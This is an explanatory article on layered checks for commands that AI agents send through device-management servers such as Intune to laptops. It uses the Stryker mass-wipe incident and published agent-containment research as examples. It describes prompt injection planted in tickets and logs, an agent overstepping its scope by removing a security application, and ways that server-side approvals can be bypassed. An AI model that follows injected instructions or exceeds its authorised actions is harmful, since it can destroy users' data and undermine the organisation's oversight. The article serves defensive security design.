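# Checking AI-issued commands at the server and again at the endpoint

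## How a command travels from an AI agent to a managed machine

Organisations that own many computers usually manage them through a management server, a central system that receives requests, decides on them and sends commands to many machines. Each managed machine, or endpoint, may be a laptop, a server or the computer in a vehicle. It runs an endpoint agent, a program with no AI in it that receives and runs commands. Administrators use these systems to install updates, collect diagnostic logs, and lock or erase lost devices. Apple and Microsoft build support for them into their operating systems, and Microsoft sells a management server called Intune.

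For most of these systems' history, requests came from people or from scripts people had written. Now they can also come from an AI agent, a language model that chooses commands and issues them through tools. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a Vulnerability Remediation Agent for Intune, then in limited public preview, that plans how to patch applications and operating systems on managed devices and carries out those plans. StackOne's *Microsoft Intune Integration for AI Agents*, a vendor's product listing, describes 43 actions that a customer's AI agent can call, including wiping a device. The listing shows only that the integration is for sale, and it is not known how many companies let an AI agent wipe devices.

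An action policy specifies which commands may run, with which arguments, on which machines and under what conditions. A server check enforces the policy before a command leaves the management server, and an endpoint check enforces it again on the machine before the command runs. A component's authority is the set of actions it can cause by itself. If only the server checks commands, the server and anyone who breaks into it have authority over everything the endpoint agents can do. An endpoint check is worthwhile to the extent that it reduces that authority.

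### One AI agent and 5,000 laptops

For example, a company might have 5,000 laptops and an AI agent that works through support tickets. The company lets the agent do only four things: collect logs from a laptop, restart services on one list, remove applications on another list, and request the wipe of one lost device. A human must approve the wipe request before it is carried out.

The harm a mistake does depends on the task. Restarting a service interrupts someone for a minute, and the support desk can reinstall an application, but wiping a laptop destroys whatever its owner had not backed up. The number of machines matters as much as the kind of action. A VPN service restart that repairs one laptop would cause an outage if it ran on all 5,000 at nine on a Monday morning.

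The example is close to ordinary practice. Apple's *Commands and queries*, the catalogue of remote commands for Apple devices, lists commands to collect enhanced logs, remove an app and erase a device "remotely and immediately". It also lists commands to clear a passcode, delete a user and set a firmware password, none of which a support agent needs. Its restart command restarts the whole device, so restarting a single service would take another mechanism, such as a script. The AI agent is therefore limited to its short list of tasks only if the company writes the list down and something enforces it.

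### From the model to the management server

Suppose a ticket reports that the VPN keeps dropping on laptop 2214. The model reads the ticket, may request a log, and proposes restarting the VPN service on that laptop. The proposal is only text until the program that calls the model turns it into a call to the management server and attaches a credential it holds, usually an access token. The first rules can therefore be applied in that program, by restricting which proposals it accepts.

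Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built such a rule into a system that collects security events from many machines and responds to them. Their model picks an action from a fixed list (block an IP address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script that the server builds from a template) and supplies an argument such as an address or a process number. It cannot write shell commands. A request of this form is a typed command, meaning a named operation with checked fields.

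AI agents that live on a user's own machine usually have no such division. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines programs such as OpenClaw, in which every stage from the prompt builder to the permission gate runs with the full privileges of the user who launched it. A fault in any stage can reach the shell, the files and the stored passwords. A managed fleet is in a better position because the model and the privileged program sit on different machines, so the company can put a check at each end of the connection.

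When the call arrives, the management server checks whose credential it carries (authentication) and whether that identity may take the requested action (authorisation). In Intune, a wipe is a single web request that names one device. Microsoft requires the request to carry a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it, with one of two permissions. *DeviceManagementManagedDevices.PrivilegedOperations.All*, a community reference page on the narrower-sounding of the two, describes it as allowing an app to wipe Intune-managed devices or reset their passcodes. The permission covers a kind of action, with no reference to laptop 2214, a ticket or a limit of one device. The request body has five documented fields for choices such as whether to keep the user's data, but none for a reason or proof that a human agreed. In the laptop example, the company would have to enforce human approval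 outside the request body.

If an AI agent and an administrator share an account, the server has no ready way to hold the agent to a stricter rule than the person. Microsoft's Device Offboarding Agent, which looked for stale devices until the company withdrew it in June 2026, ran under the identity and permissions of the administrator who had set it up. Microsoft limited the harm by requiring an administrator's approval before the agent changed anything. For the Vulnerability Remediation Agent, Microsoft describes a move to a separate agent identity, which administrators cannot reverse. The support agent in the example also needs its own identity so that the company can attach the agent's short list of tasks to it.

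After authorisation, the server in Koutidis and colleagues' system confirms that the proposed action belongs to the vocabulary and that every argument fits its schema, such as a strict pattern for IP addresses. It then fills in a command template for the right operating system, checks the result against a list of permitted programs, and scans it for characters with a special meaning to the shell. These checks are thorough, but they all run on the server, and the paper's threat model excludes a compromised server. If the server were compromised, the endpoint agent would offer little further resistance, because it runs whatever arrives.

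### From the channel to the operating system

The server usually notifies the laptop that a command is waiting, and the laptop fetches it. An Apple device responds to the notification by polling the server, fetching the command, processing it, reporting the result and checking for more. Windows works in a similar way. The management server authenticates to Microsoft's notification service with an identifier and a secret, and sends the notification to a channel address supplied by the device. According to Microsoft, the notification has no payload and only prompts the device to open a management session. Someone who stole the identifier, the secret and the channel addresses could therefore prompt laptops to open a session, but could not send them a command through the notification.

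The session itself needs other credentials. According to Apple's *Check-in*, the device first validates the server's TLS certificate, the same kind that identifies a website, and then presents its own client certificate, which its management profile specifies. These certificates identify the two machines, and therefore where a command came from, but not whether the command should have been sent. If the genuine server sends a wipe command by mistake, the command still passes every check at this step.

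Commands can also be delayed on the way to the laptop. The laptop may be switched off or out of range, so the notification service can hold a notification until it reconnects, and the server can set an expiry on the notification. Suppose an employee loses a laptop on Monday, a manager approves a wipe on Tuesday, and the employee finds the laptop on Thursday and opens it. The approval was sound when the manager gave it, but the policy should specify whether the wipe should still run on Thursday. The laptop is well placed to apply that policy because it can check the circumstances when the command arrives.

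On the laptop, the endpoint agent handles the command. Patch My PC, a software vendor, describes Intune's endpoint agent for Windows as a service that already runs in the system context while the machine is at the logon screen. The system context is the operating system's own account, which has power over nearly everything on the machine. Microsoft's *Use PowerShell Scripts on Windows Devices in Intune* explains that an administrator can run a script either with the signed-in user's credentials or in the system context. Nobody at the laptop types a password for the second option, because the endpoint agent always has that authority and needs only a command from the server to use it.

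An endpoint check belongs between the command's arrival and its execution. Intune has a similar check, an option to require that a trusted publisher has signed the script. The signature identifies the publisher but does not show that anyone approved running the script on laptop 2214 today. The administrator also sets this option on the same page that uploads the script. Because someone who controls that page can upload an unsigned script and choose "No", the option does not limit the server's authority.

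Finally, the operating system executes the command. It applies its own permission rules, but a request from the system account satisfies almost all of them, so these rules help only if the company gives the endpoint agent less privilege. The command is also hard to withdraw by this stage. Microsoft warns that when a company stops managing a Windows device, scripts already stored there can still run until the endpoint agent next checks in, which it usually does every eight hours.

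### How the AI agent comes to issue a wrong command

An AI agent can send a harmful command down this path even when no credential has been compromised and no intruder is in the system. The simplest cause is misunderstanding. In a live test, Koutidis and colleagues fed their system 54 alerts from three staged attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions, 36 of them correct. In one of the five errors, the model proposed killing a process but took the target from the wrong field of the alert. In the other four, a valid account was being abused, and the model proposed blocking an IP address when the expected response was to disable the user. None of the actions ran, because the researchers had set the system to require manual approval for each one.

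Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. The researchers report that their validator would have rejected the wrong process target, which did not fit the schema. The four address blocks were well formed and on the permitted list, so a check on form would have accepted them. The researchers consider these errors contained because the fixed vocabulary limited the model to a set of permitted actions that they regard as safe. In the laptop example, the equivalent error would be a request to wipe laptop 2241 when the lost one is 2214, and every field in that request would be valid. The test was small (one model of 14 billion parameters, one endpoint, three scenarios), so it illustrates such errors but provides little evidence of how often they occur.

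A second cause is prompt injection, in which text the model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. A support agent constantly reads tickets, which anyone with a company account can write, and logs, which include what strangers' computers send to the machine. An outsider can try to log in with a "username" that is really a sentence telling the model to disregard its orders, and the log will record it word for word. Koutidis and colleagues disguised 200 hostile prompts as log entries and asked their model whether each contained an injection. It recognised 50. The test did not measure whether the model would obey the prompts, which were adapted from public collections of harmful requests, not from attempts to steer a fleet. In their live test, splicing an injection into an alert did not change the model's correct proposal.

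The AI agent may also exceed its authorised scope without an outsider prompting it. Asked to fix a VPN, it might remove a security application that interferes with the connection, because removal solves the problem and the token allows it. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the United States' cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance with the American NSA and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its notice lists privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and gaps in accountability among the risks that AI agents introduce. TechInformed reports that the agencies also warn that AI agents with too much privilege can amplify a single compromise, and that they describe a "confused deputy" scenario. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone without authority induces to use its own. These are expert warnings, not measured rates, but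 they closely fit the command path, where someone without authority could induce the AI agent to use its token on their behalf.

### What does not count as a second check

Companies often mistake another safeguard they already have for a second check. A simple test is whether the laptop would still refuse a forbidden command if an intruder controlled the management server.

Asking the same model again fails that test. Koutidis and colleagues tried a version of this, in which a proxy put extra screening questions to the same 14-billion-parameter model before and after the main call. Detection of the hostile log entries rose from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless lines, while the median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. That is a large gain for a support agent if the delay is acceptable. However, 11 of the 200 entries still got past, and the screening covers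 only the model's inputs and outputs, so an intruder at the server can send a wipe without using the model. A different AI reviewer has the same limitation if it works from the same place. Microsoft notes that Intune's Change Review Agent, which helps to examine configuration changes before deployment, operates under the identity and permissions of the administrator who set it up.

A second human approval is stronger, and it may be the best protection available against one careless or dishonest administrator. But the approval usually takes place at the management server. Microsoft planned that in early 2026 Intune would start showing approvals for actions recommended by AI agents in the same view as approvals that need more than one administrator. The approver relies on the server to display the right device, record the answer and send the matching command. An intruder in control of the server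 could display laptop 2214 and wipe another, or send the command without asking for approval. The human approval in the laptop example has this weakness too, unless the laptop receives evidence of the approval that it can verify itself.

Logging helps after a command has run. The server that Koutidis and colleagues built logs every command, the model's stated reasons and the result. With such a log, a support desk could trace forty mistaken removals to one misleading ticket and reinstall the applications. After a mistaken wipe, however, the data is already gone by the time the support desk sees the record. If the only copy of the log is on the management server, an intruder there may be able to alter it.

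## What an attacker gains from each compromised component

An endpoint agent that runs in the system context can do almost anything to its laptop, and A is the full set of those actions. The server check permits a smaller set, S, and the endpoint check permits a set E, which may or may not equal S. Each action is one operation with its arguments, on one machine, under stated conditions, so wiping laptop 2214 and wiping laptop 2241 are separate actions.

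While both checks work, a command runs only if the server policy and the endpoint policy both permit it, so the commands that can run are S ∩ E. An attacker who takes over the server can skip its check and run any command in E. Without an endpoint check, the attacker could run any command in A, the set of commands the endpoint agents are able to run. A company can estimate how much the endpoint check helps by listing the commands that its agents could run but its endpoint policy refuses.

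An attacker who takes over a laptop can perform any action in A on that laptop, whatever the two policies contain. The other 4,999 laptops still have their own checks and an uncompromised server, unless the attacker can command the server from the compromised laptop, for example with an access token that an administrator left there. The attacker could also reach other machines indirectly through prompt injection, since instructions in the logs of laptop 2214 might steer the AI agent into requesting actions on them. The server and the other laptops would still check those requests, so the attacker would get at most the actions that both policies allow, S ∩ E.

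### A compromised server in the example fleet

Suppose the company writes the support agent's four tasks into both policies. Each laptop accepts a wipe only with a signed approval, which is a cryptographically signed statement that this command may run on this laptop within a set period. The company keeps the signing key away from the management server.

If the fleet had only the server check, an attacker who compromised the server could wipe all 5,000 laptops or run their own script on each one. With the endpoint check, every laptop refuses the script, and refuses any wipe that lacks a valid approval. The attacker could try to trick an approver into signing a wipe, but would need a signature for each laptop.

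The attacker can still collect the logs of the whole fleet, remove every listed application from every laptop, and restart the VPN service everywhere at once. Each laptop permits these commands and cannot detect that 4,999 others have just received the same one. In effect, E consists of 5,000 separate local policies, and a rule about the whole fleet, such as "one laptop at a time", exists only in S. A compromised server no longer enforces that rule, although each laptop can still limit how often it accepts a command. In this example, the second check reduces the worst outcome from permanent loss of data to an outage and a leak of logs.

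The second check helps much less when the attacker has only misled the model. A sound server already confines the AI agent to S, and if the two policies are identical, S ∩ E equals S. The endpoint check then matters only if the server check is faulty or someone bypasses it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes such a case for Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. An attacker plants a log line telling an AI agent to scale a shop's checkout service down to zero copies. A gateway between the agent and its tools should refuse the request. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the Kubernetes API server, which receives every change to the cluster, applies an overlapping rule and refuses the request. That rule also applies if an attacker steals a token and calls the API server directly. The example is hypothetical, and the paper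 reports no measured attack rates.

The table below lists what an attacker gains by compromising each component alone, assuming the company keeps the approval key and the laptops' copies of the policy out of the management server's reach.

| Compromised component | With a server check only | With server and endpoint checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any command that the server permits the AI agent (S) | Any command that both policies permit (S ∩ E), which is the same as S if the policies are identical |
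| Management server | Anything the endpoint agents can do, on all 5,000 laptops (A) | Whatever each laptop permits (E): logs, listed restarts and listed removals on all laptops, but no wipe without an approval |
| Channel, if the attacker can impersonate the server | A on every laptop that accepts the impersonation | E on those laptops |
| Approval key | Forged approvals for wipes, if the attacker can also submit requests to the server | The same, because a forged approval satisfies both checks; the other rules in both policies still apply |
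| Policy store on the server side | The power to rewrite S, and so to obtain anything in A through an account that can submit requests | E, if the store cannot change the laptops' copies; otherwise A |
| Endpoint agent | A on that laptop | A on that laptop |

An attacker on the channel who cannot impersonate the server can still drop or delay commands, but cannot create new ones.

*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of something close to the approval-key row. In a chain of four software agents, a "validator" approved tasks and an "executor" carried them out on a database of emails. The executor could require a signed approval, look the action up in a separate policy, or do both. The researchers then replaced the validator with a compromised routine that approved everything and held the signing secret.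 Every unsafe task ran when there was no protection. Every unsafe task also ran when the executor checked only signatures, because the attacker could sign anything and a signature shows where an approval came from, not whether the action is permitted. When the executor checked only the policy, no unsafe task ran.

That comparison used 60 tasks, one model and a single run of each condition, and the same group wrote both the tasks and the policy. It supports the logic of the table better than any particular rate of protection. For the laptops, it means that a valid approval should be one condition in E and should never replace the rest of the policy, because a laptop that runs anything with a valid signature gives whoever holds the key all of A.

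The table also leaves out what an attacker can prevent. A command must pass both checks, so whoever controls either one can block it. An intruder at the server could withhold security updates from the whole fleet, and the endpoint check could not stop this. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) acknowledges this about its own design, in which a compromised component can wrongly block actions but cannot widen what a central policy engine has authorised.

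### The older principles behind two checks

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made the case for dividing authority in this way. It lists separation of privilege among eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Under this principle, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. Different programs, organisations or people can hold the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the mechanism protects. The paper credits Roger Needham with making this observation in 1973.

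The benefit of checking commands twice depends on who can change the policies. If the same administrator account can change both the server's policy and the laptops' policy, an attacker needs only that account to get past both checks.

Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they advise scepticism about any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The principle matters on the laptop because the endpoint check limits only the commands that pass through it. A second management product, a remote-support tool or a script already on the disk may reach the operating system by another path.

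AI agents create more of these paths. *guardscope* (2026), which proposes a way to measure what runtime controls check, describes gateways that receive the full details of an agent's tool requests but miss other actions. For example, the program around the model can start tools as local processes, and code the agent writes can open network connections directly. The framework therefore compares what a control reports with what the operating system's kernel observed. A company could make the same comparison on a laptop before trusting its estimate of E.

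*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) shows why it also matters what a check tests. In its "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, a compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it because the compiler had permission to write there. The company lost the billing information.

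Running the same permission check a second time would not have saved the file. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to keep them separate. A management server is similar, since it uses its own power over 5,000 laptops on behalf of whoever sends a request. If the laptop checks only whether the server may order a wipe, the check always passes. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. A signed approval for wiping laptop 2214 is similar, because it names the laptop and gives permission to wipe only that one.

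The third source, *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), concerns where a check belongs. It argues that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a connection. It describes a network at M.I.T. that verified a checksum on every hop between gateways. Programmers assumed that this made transfers reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million it passed. Over time it corrupted an operating system's source files, which their owners had to repair by hand from old printed listings.

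The fleet's management server is in the same position as that gateway. TLS protects a command on its way into and out of the server, but it would not detect the server changing "2214" to "2241" in between. The two ends of an approval are the person who gave it and the laptop that acts on it, so the laptop needs a way to compare what it received with what that person approved.

This argument has limits. The server check is more than a convenience for rejecting bad commands early, because the server has information that no laptop has, such as how many wipes the company has ordered that day. Saltzer and colleagues justify lower-level checks only as a way to improve performance, but they were writing mainly about reliability. An end is also not always more trustworthy than the middle. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, makes trust a criterion for deciding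 whether to place a function locally or at the ends. A stolen laptop can't be relied on to decide whether to erase itself, which is one reason to keep both checks.

### What the second check cannot stop

A harmful command that belongs to both S and E passes both checks. If a support ticket gives the wrong laptop number and the approver signs the wipe command without noticing, the wrong laptop is wiped with valid approval. Podala Narasimha lists harmful but permitted actions among the risks that remain in his Kubernetes design, since a policy can block arguments known to be bad but not permitted restarts that are unwise. A third copy of the policy would not stop such commands, so the company has to narrow the policy, improve the approval, or make the action easier to undo.

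An endpoint check with the same rules as the server is useful, but only if an attacker who controls the server cannot change the endpoint's copy. While the server works, the endpoint check refuses nothing that the server would have sent. Once an attacker controls the server, the laptop's copy still holds them to the original rules. Without that copy, they would have all of A.

Many designs send policy to the endpoint from a central service. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the endpoint receives a directive describing the state a machine must be in, and refuses an action if the machine is not in that state. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* describes a system Microsoft has announced that coordinates restrictions across many enforcement points as an agent's apparent risk changes. Central coordination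 lets the company tighten every control at once when an AI agent starts to misbehave. But if the same service can also loosen the laptops' rules, an attacker who controls it can set E to whatever they like, regardless of how many enforcement points there are.

The AAM/5C model keeps its policies out of the agents' reach. Two people must sign any change, a separate authority seals it with its own key, and the agents cannot write to the repository that stores the policies. A compromised component can still distort a decision without changing the policy, because the policy engine relies on some facts that other components supply. The laptops have the same problem. Suppose the endpoint policy permits a wipe only if someone has reported the laptop lost, and the laptop checks this by querying the management server. An attacker who controls the server can then falsely confirm the report, and the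 policy will permit the wipe.

A permitted command may also weaken the check itself. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the general problem by asking whether a user called O'Hara could ever access a certain file. The answer depends on whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, whether O'Hara can change who is allowed to change them, and so on. In the example fleet, the endpoint policy lets the server remove applications on a list. If someone adds the endpoint check's own software to that list, an attacker can remove it with a permitted command and then send anything in A. An attacker could also disable the check if E allowed arbitrary scripts in the system context, since a single script could switch it off. The company must therefore judge E by everything an attacker could reach through a sequence of permitted commands.

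Someone with administrator rights on a laptop can usually disable the endpoint check without using the server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, lists the host operating system, the policy and the program that enforces it among the parts that must work correctly for any of its guarantees to hold. Disabling the check adds little to what the attacker can do, because an administrator can already erase the laptop. The check is meant to protect the laptop from a compromised server, and it offers little protection from someone who already controls the machine.

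The claim that the other 4,999 laptops stay safe also assumes that an attacker must break into them one by one. They all run the same endpoint agent, so one flaw might open every one of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes this point about identical AI agents deployed across an organisation. Because they share the same exposure, the usual assumption that failures are independent does not hold. The paper still ranks independent control over what agents can do among the most reliable defences, because an agent without the authority to delete protected data cannot delete it on its own, even if its model has been compromised.

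### What published AI designs leave uncovered

Most recent designs for controlling AI agents address a compromised model and assume that the software around it is sound. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) is unusually explicit about this. In the system it describes, an AI agent investigates a suspected network attack and submits a report. A program called the dispatcher accepts the report only if it has the required fields and requests an action in the manifest, a file listing what the agent may request. The dispatcher then calls an adapter, which changes the network.

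The threat model treats the language model as untrusted, but trusts the dispatcher, the validation code, the adapter and the source of monitoring data. An attacker can generate traffic, trigger alerts and influence the evidence the language model reads. The researchers do not consider an attacker who compromises the dispatcher, edits a manifest or sends commands straight to the adapter. They study how well S holds when the language model is wrong.

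Across 18 simulated attacks, the dispatcher accepted 13 reports, and the resulting network blocks contained the attack each time. It rejected four reports that lacked the required structure, and in the remaining trial the model submitted a valid report that requested no action. The attack ran to completion in those five trials, infecting seven machines and stealing four files. The trials did not include prompt injection, though the researchers argue that the manifest would limit what a misled model could do.

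None of this limits an attacker who controls the dispatcher. The dispatcher does all the validation, so that attacker could order a block that no manifest permits. Barbieri and colleagues point out that a badly chosen block can affect shared services, update paths or monitoring channels. An attacker could therefore use the defensive system to cut machines off from security updates. An independent policy at the adapter, or on the machines whose traffic it blocks, would be the equivalent of E.

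Other designs depend on similar assumptions about which components an attacker cannot control. Podala Narasimha assumes that the gateway, the policy engines and the Kubernetes control plane, which includes the API server, are all trustworthy. His second check therefore helps against a misconfigured or bypassed gateway, but an attacker who controls the API server also controls the second check. In Jing's *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a policy gate approves each action and a separate executor checks the approval again before running the action. Jing assumes that the adversary, either the AI agent or someone who has subverted it through prompt injection, cannot modify the gate, the policy file or the log.

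Jing's tests show the value of a second mechanism that works differently from the first. Adding an operating-system sandbox to a version that already had the gate and the executor's checks cut the rate of successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. Those figures rely partly on a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, the overall rate was similar at 7.6%, but many individual cases came out differently. These results apply to a hostile agent with every control intact.

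*Parallax* (2026) most sharply separates the AI agent from the component that executes its actions. It treats the agent's process as fully compromised and doesn't let it execute anything. A second process, the engine, validates each proposed action and carries it out with full access to the host machine. This protects the host from the agent, but an attacker who compromises the engine controls both validation and execution. In the example fleet, an attacker who compromises the management server gains the same control over 5,000 laptops, unless each laptop has its own policy.

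## What attacks on remote-management systems show

On 11 March 2026, intruders erased tens of thousands of machines at Stryker, an American maker of surgical and medical equipment, through the company's own management server. Stryker (2026) confirmed five days later, in a letter from its chief executive, Kevin Lobo, that the intruders had used Microsoft Intune. Laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers stopped working. People sent these commands, not an AI agent, but the attack shows what a compromised management server can do when endpoints run every command it sends.

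### The wipe at Stryker

Stryker has not published a full account of how the intruders got in. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays a report by the technology news site BleepingComputer. BleepingComputer's unnamed source said that the intruders compromised an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator account, which has the highest level of control over a company's Microsoft services. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, treats this sequence as an inference because Stryker has not confirmed it. The sequence matches the pattern that Perez (2026) describes in *Hardening Intune* for most attacks of this kind. Perez attributes these attacks to a failure to govern access, not to a vulnerability in Intune. If that is right, Intune correctly accepted the intruders' credentials as valid.

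The wipes were quick, taking place between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC, according to a BleepingComputer source cited by SOCRadar. Employees' Reddit posts, collected in Tom's Hardware's *Iran hacking group claims attack on med-tech company Stryker*, mention devices going blank at about 3:30 a.m. on the American east coast, which is 7:30 UTC and within that window. Few of Stryker's American staff would have been at work to notice at that hour.

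Counts of the wiped machines conflict. Handala, the Iran-linked group that claimed the attack, said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. BleepingComputer's source put the number at nearly 80,000 devices. Lobo later told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, according to MedTech Dive. That figure covers only laptops, so it could be consistent with BleepingComputer's. Handala's figure is harder to accept because it implies more than three machines for each of the 56,000 employees reported on Stryker's website, and the group had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

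Stryker at first reported no sign of malware. On 23 March, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) corrected this, reporting that investigators had found a malicious file that the intruders used to run commands and hide their activity, though it could not spread. The wipes needed no malware, because erasing a device is an ordinary function of Intune. The correction matters more for logging, because it shows that the intruders took steps to hide what they did.

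The business effects lasted for weeks. On the day of the attack, Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, cited reports from Ireland that Stryker had sent home more than 5,000 workers there. It also quoted a professional at a large American university medical system who could not order surgical supplies. Stryker acknowledged disruption to order processing, manufacturing and shipping, and said shipping delays had forced some operations using patient-specific implants to be rescheduled. The company's medical products kept working because they did not depend on its internal Microsoft systems.

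MedTech Dive reports that Stryker did not restore operations until the first week of April. First-quarter sales grew 2.6% to $6 billion, compared with growth of 10% to nearly 12% in each quarter of the previous year. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets calculated that organic sales, which exclude effects such as acquisitions, were about $317 million below analysts' expectations. Stryker gave no total for lost sales, and Lobo maintained that the company had lost no business overall. In an amended regulatory filing of 9 April, Stryker (2026) judged the attack's effect on the first quarter material but left its full-year forecast unchanged. The investment news site MarketBeat reports that adjusted earnings per share fell 8.5%, which the finance chief attributed partly to the attack and partly to tariffs and interest costs.

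### Which endpoint rules would have mattered at Stryker

The devices worked as designed. As far as the public accounts show, each one received a genuine command from its own management server, so a laptop that checked only the sender would have found nothing wrong. A malware scanner would have had no malware to find, since the wipe function is part of the operating system. Limiting how many wipes each laptop accepts would also have failed, because a single wipe erases the laptop.

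Requiring a signed approval before a laptop accepts a wipe could have stopped the attack, but only if the intruders could not produce approvals. That is hard to ensure when they control a Global Administrator account, which can reset passwords and create users. If approvers signed in to the approval system with their ordinary Microsoft accounts, the intruders might have signed in as them. The signing keys would have had to be somewhere the administrator account could not reach, such as on hardware tokens the approvers carried. Even without approvals, a delay of one working day enforced on the laptop would have outlasted the reported three-hour window and given Stryker time to react.

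Stryker could not easily have added either rule itself. The operating system carries out the wipe through its own management software, so Microsoft, Apple or Google would probably have to provide the check. Apple and Google already offer enrolment modes for employees' personal phones that let an employer remove company apps and data but not erase the whole phone. A phone enrolled this way rejects a full-wipe command no matter who controls the management server.

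That limit would have been valuable at Stryker. An employee told the Irish Examiner that every personal phone with Microsoft Outlook was wiped, according to Krebs on Security. Tom's Hardware reports that other employees wrote that they were locked out of their accounts because the wipe had removed their two-factor authentication. It is unclear how Stryker had enrolled these phones or whether every report describes a full wipe.

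Perez suggests the simpler precaution of keeping at least one administrator's recovery workstation out of Intune. This is the strictest possible endpoint policy, because the machine accepts no commands from the server. It would not have saved the 40,000 laptops, but it would leave a company with a working machine from which to regain control. Someone would have to update and secure that workstation by other means.

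### How Multi Admin Approval works

A week after the attack, CISA (2026) published an alert that named Stryker and urged organisations to secure their management systems. It recommended giving each administrative role only the permissions it needs and limiting which devices the role can act on. It also recommended phishing-resistant sign-in methods and an Intune feature called Multi Admin Approval, which requires a second administrator to approve sensitive changes.

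CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) had recommended the feature a year earlier for changes to apps, scripts and the approval policies themselves. By December 2025, Microsoft's documentation also listed wipes among the actions the feature could cover. Stryker's letter does not mention whether the company had turned it on.

A company turns the feature on by creating an access policy for one type of resource and naming a group of approvers. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* lists the types: apps, compliance policies, configuration policies, administrative roles, scripts for Windows devices, device categories, the access policies themselves, and the actions that wipe, retire or delete a device. Restarting a device is not on the list. Wiping laptop 2214 in the example fleet would work as follows.

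1. An administrator who has permission to wipe devices requests the wipe and writes a justification. Intune holds the request.
2. A second administrator opens the request and approves or rejects it. This person must belong to the approver group and have permission to read the type of resource concerned. Nobody can approve their own request, and a Global Administrator's request also needs someone else's approval.
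3. The first administrator returns to the approved request and selects "Complete".
4. Intune sends the wipe command to the laptop.

A request expires if nobody acts on it for three days. Intune does not notify approvers that a request is waiting, so Microsoft advises administrators to contact them directly when a change is urgent.

AdminDroid, which sells administration tools for Microsoft products, notes that an approver must accept or reject a bulk wipe as a whole. If one laptop in a list of 300 is wrong, its data will be erased with the rest unless the approver notices the mistake, rejects the entire request and asks for a corrected one. AdminDroid also warns that if a company creates several access policies for wipes, an approver named in any of them can approve a request.

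Every step before the last takes place in Intune, and Microsoft describes no step that sends the approval to the device. An intruder in control of Intune could therefore skip Multi Admin Approval, like any approval given at the management server, and the laptop would receive the same wipe command. Multi Admin Approval narrows S but leaves E unchanged.

The feature is still a serious obstacle to an intruder who has only one administrator's account. Perez believes it would have directly prevented most attacks that wipe whole fleets, but Recast Software, another vendor of management tools, says a Global Administrator can always work around it. Both can be right, because an ordinary Intune administrator would be blocked without a second person, while someone able to create accounts and change group memberships might be able to act as that second person. The intruders at Stryker reportedly created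 a Global Administrator account, so it is uncertain whether the feature would have stopped them or only delayed them.

In April 2026, Microsoft also began to bring AI into the approval itself, with a public preview that adds suggestions from its Change Review Agent to the approval pages for Windows PowerShell scripts. The suggestions may help an approver who would struggle to judge a long script alone, but an approver who accepts them by habit contributes little.

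### Whether an application's requests skip approval

Software often calls Intune under an application identity, a credential that belongs to the program rather than to a signed-in person. AI agents often run this way too, so it matters whether Multi Admin Approval applies to such requests. AdminDroid states that actions taken with application permissions bypass approval. That was true when the feature covered only requests from signed-in administrators, but Microsoft's current documentation contradicts it.

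According to Microsoft, Intune now holds an application's request until it is approved whenever an access policy protects the resource. *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* (Reinhard, 2026) dates the change to Intune's June 2026 release. The transition was untidy, which helps explain the conflicting advice online. According to a timeline by Patch My PC, a change at Microsoft unexpectedly blocked applications on 26 March, and Microsoft released a fix soon after. In early June, Microsoft briefly announced the new rule in its documentation, then withdrew it. Microsoft formally announced the rule in the week of 22 June.

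Under the new procedure, the program sends its request with a written justification in a request header. Intune first refuses the request and returns an approval code. An administrator must then approve the request in the Intune admin centre, which an application cannot do for itself. After approval, the program sends the original request again with the code attached. The support agent in the example fleet could therefore ask to wipe laptop 2214, but it would have to wait for a person to approve the request. Microsoft's instructions do not cover what Intune does if the second request differs from the first, for example by naming laptop 2241.

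The protection applies only where a company has created an access policy, and the company can exclude an application from that policy if a second administrator approves. Reinhard considers exclusion the more realistic option for fully automated work, because an unattended program cannot approve itself. He also calls every excluded application a bypass and advises companies to protect its credentials as they would those of a privileged account.

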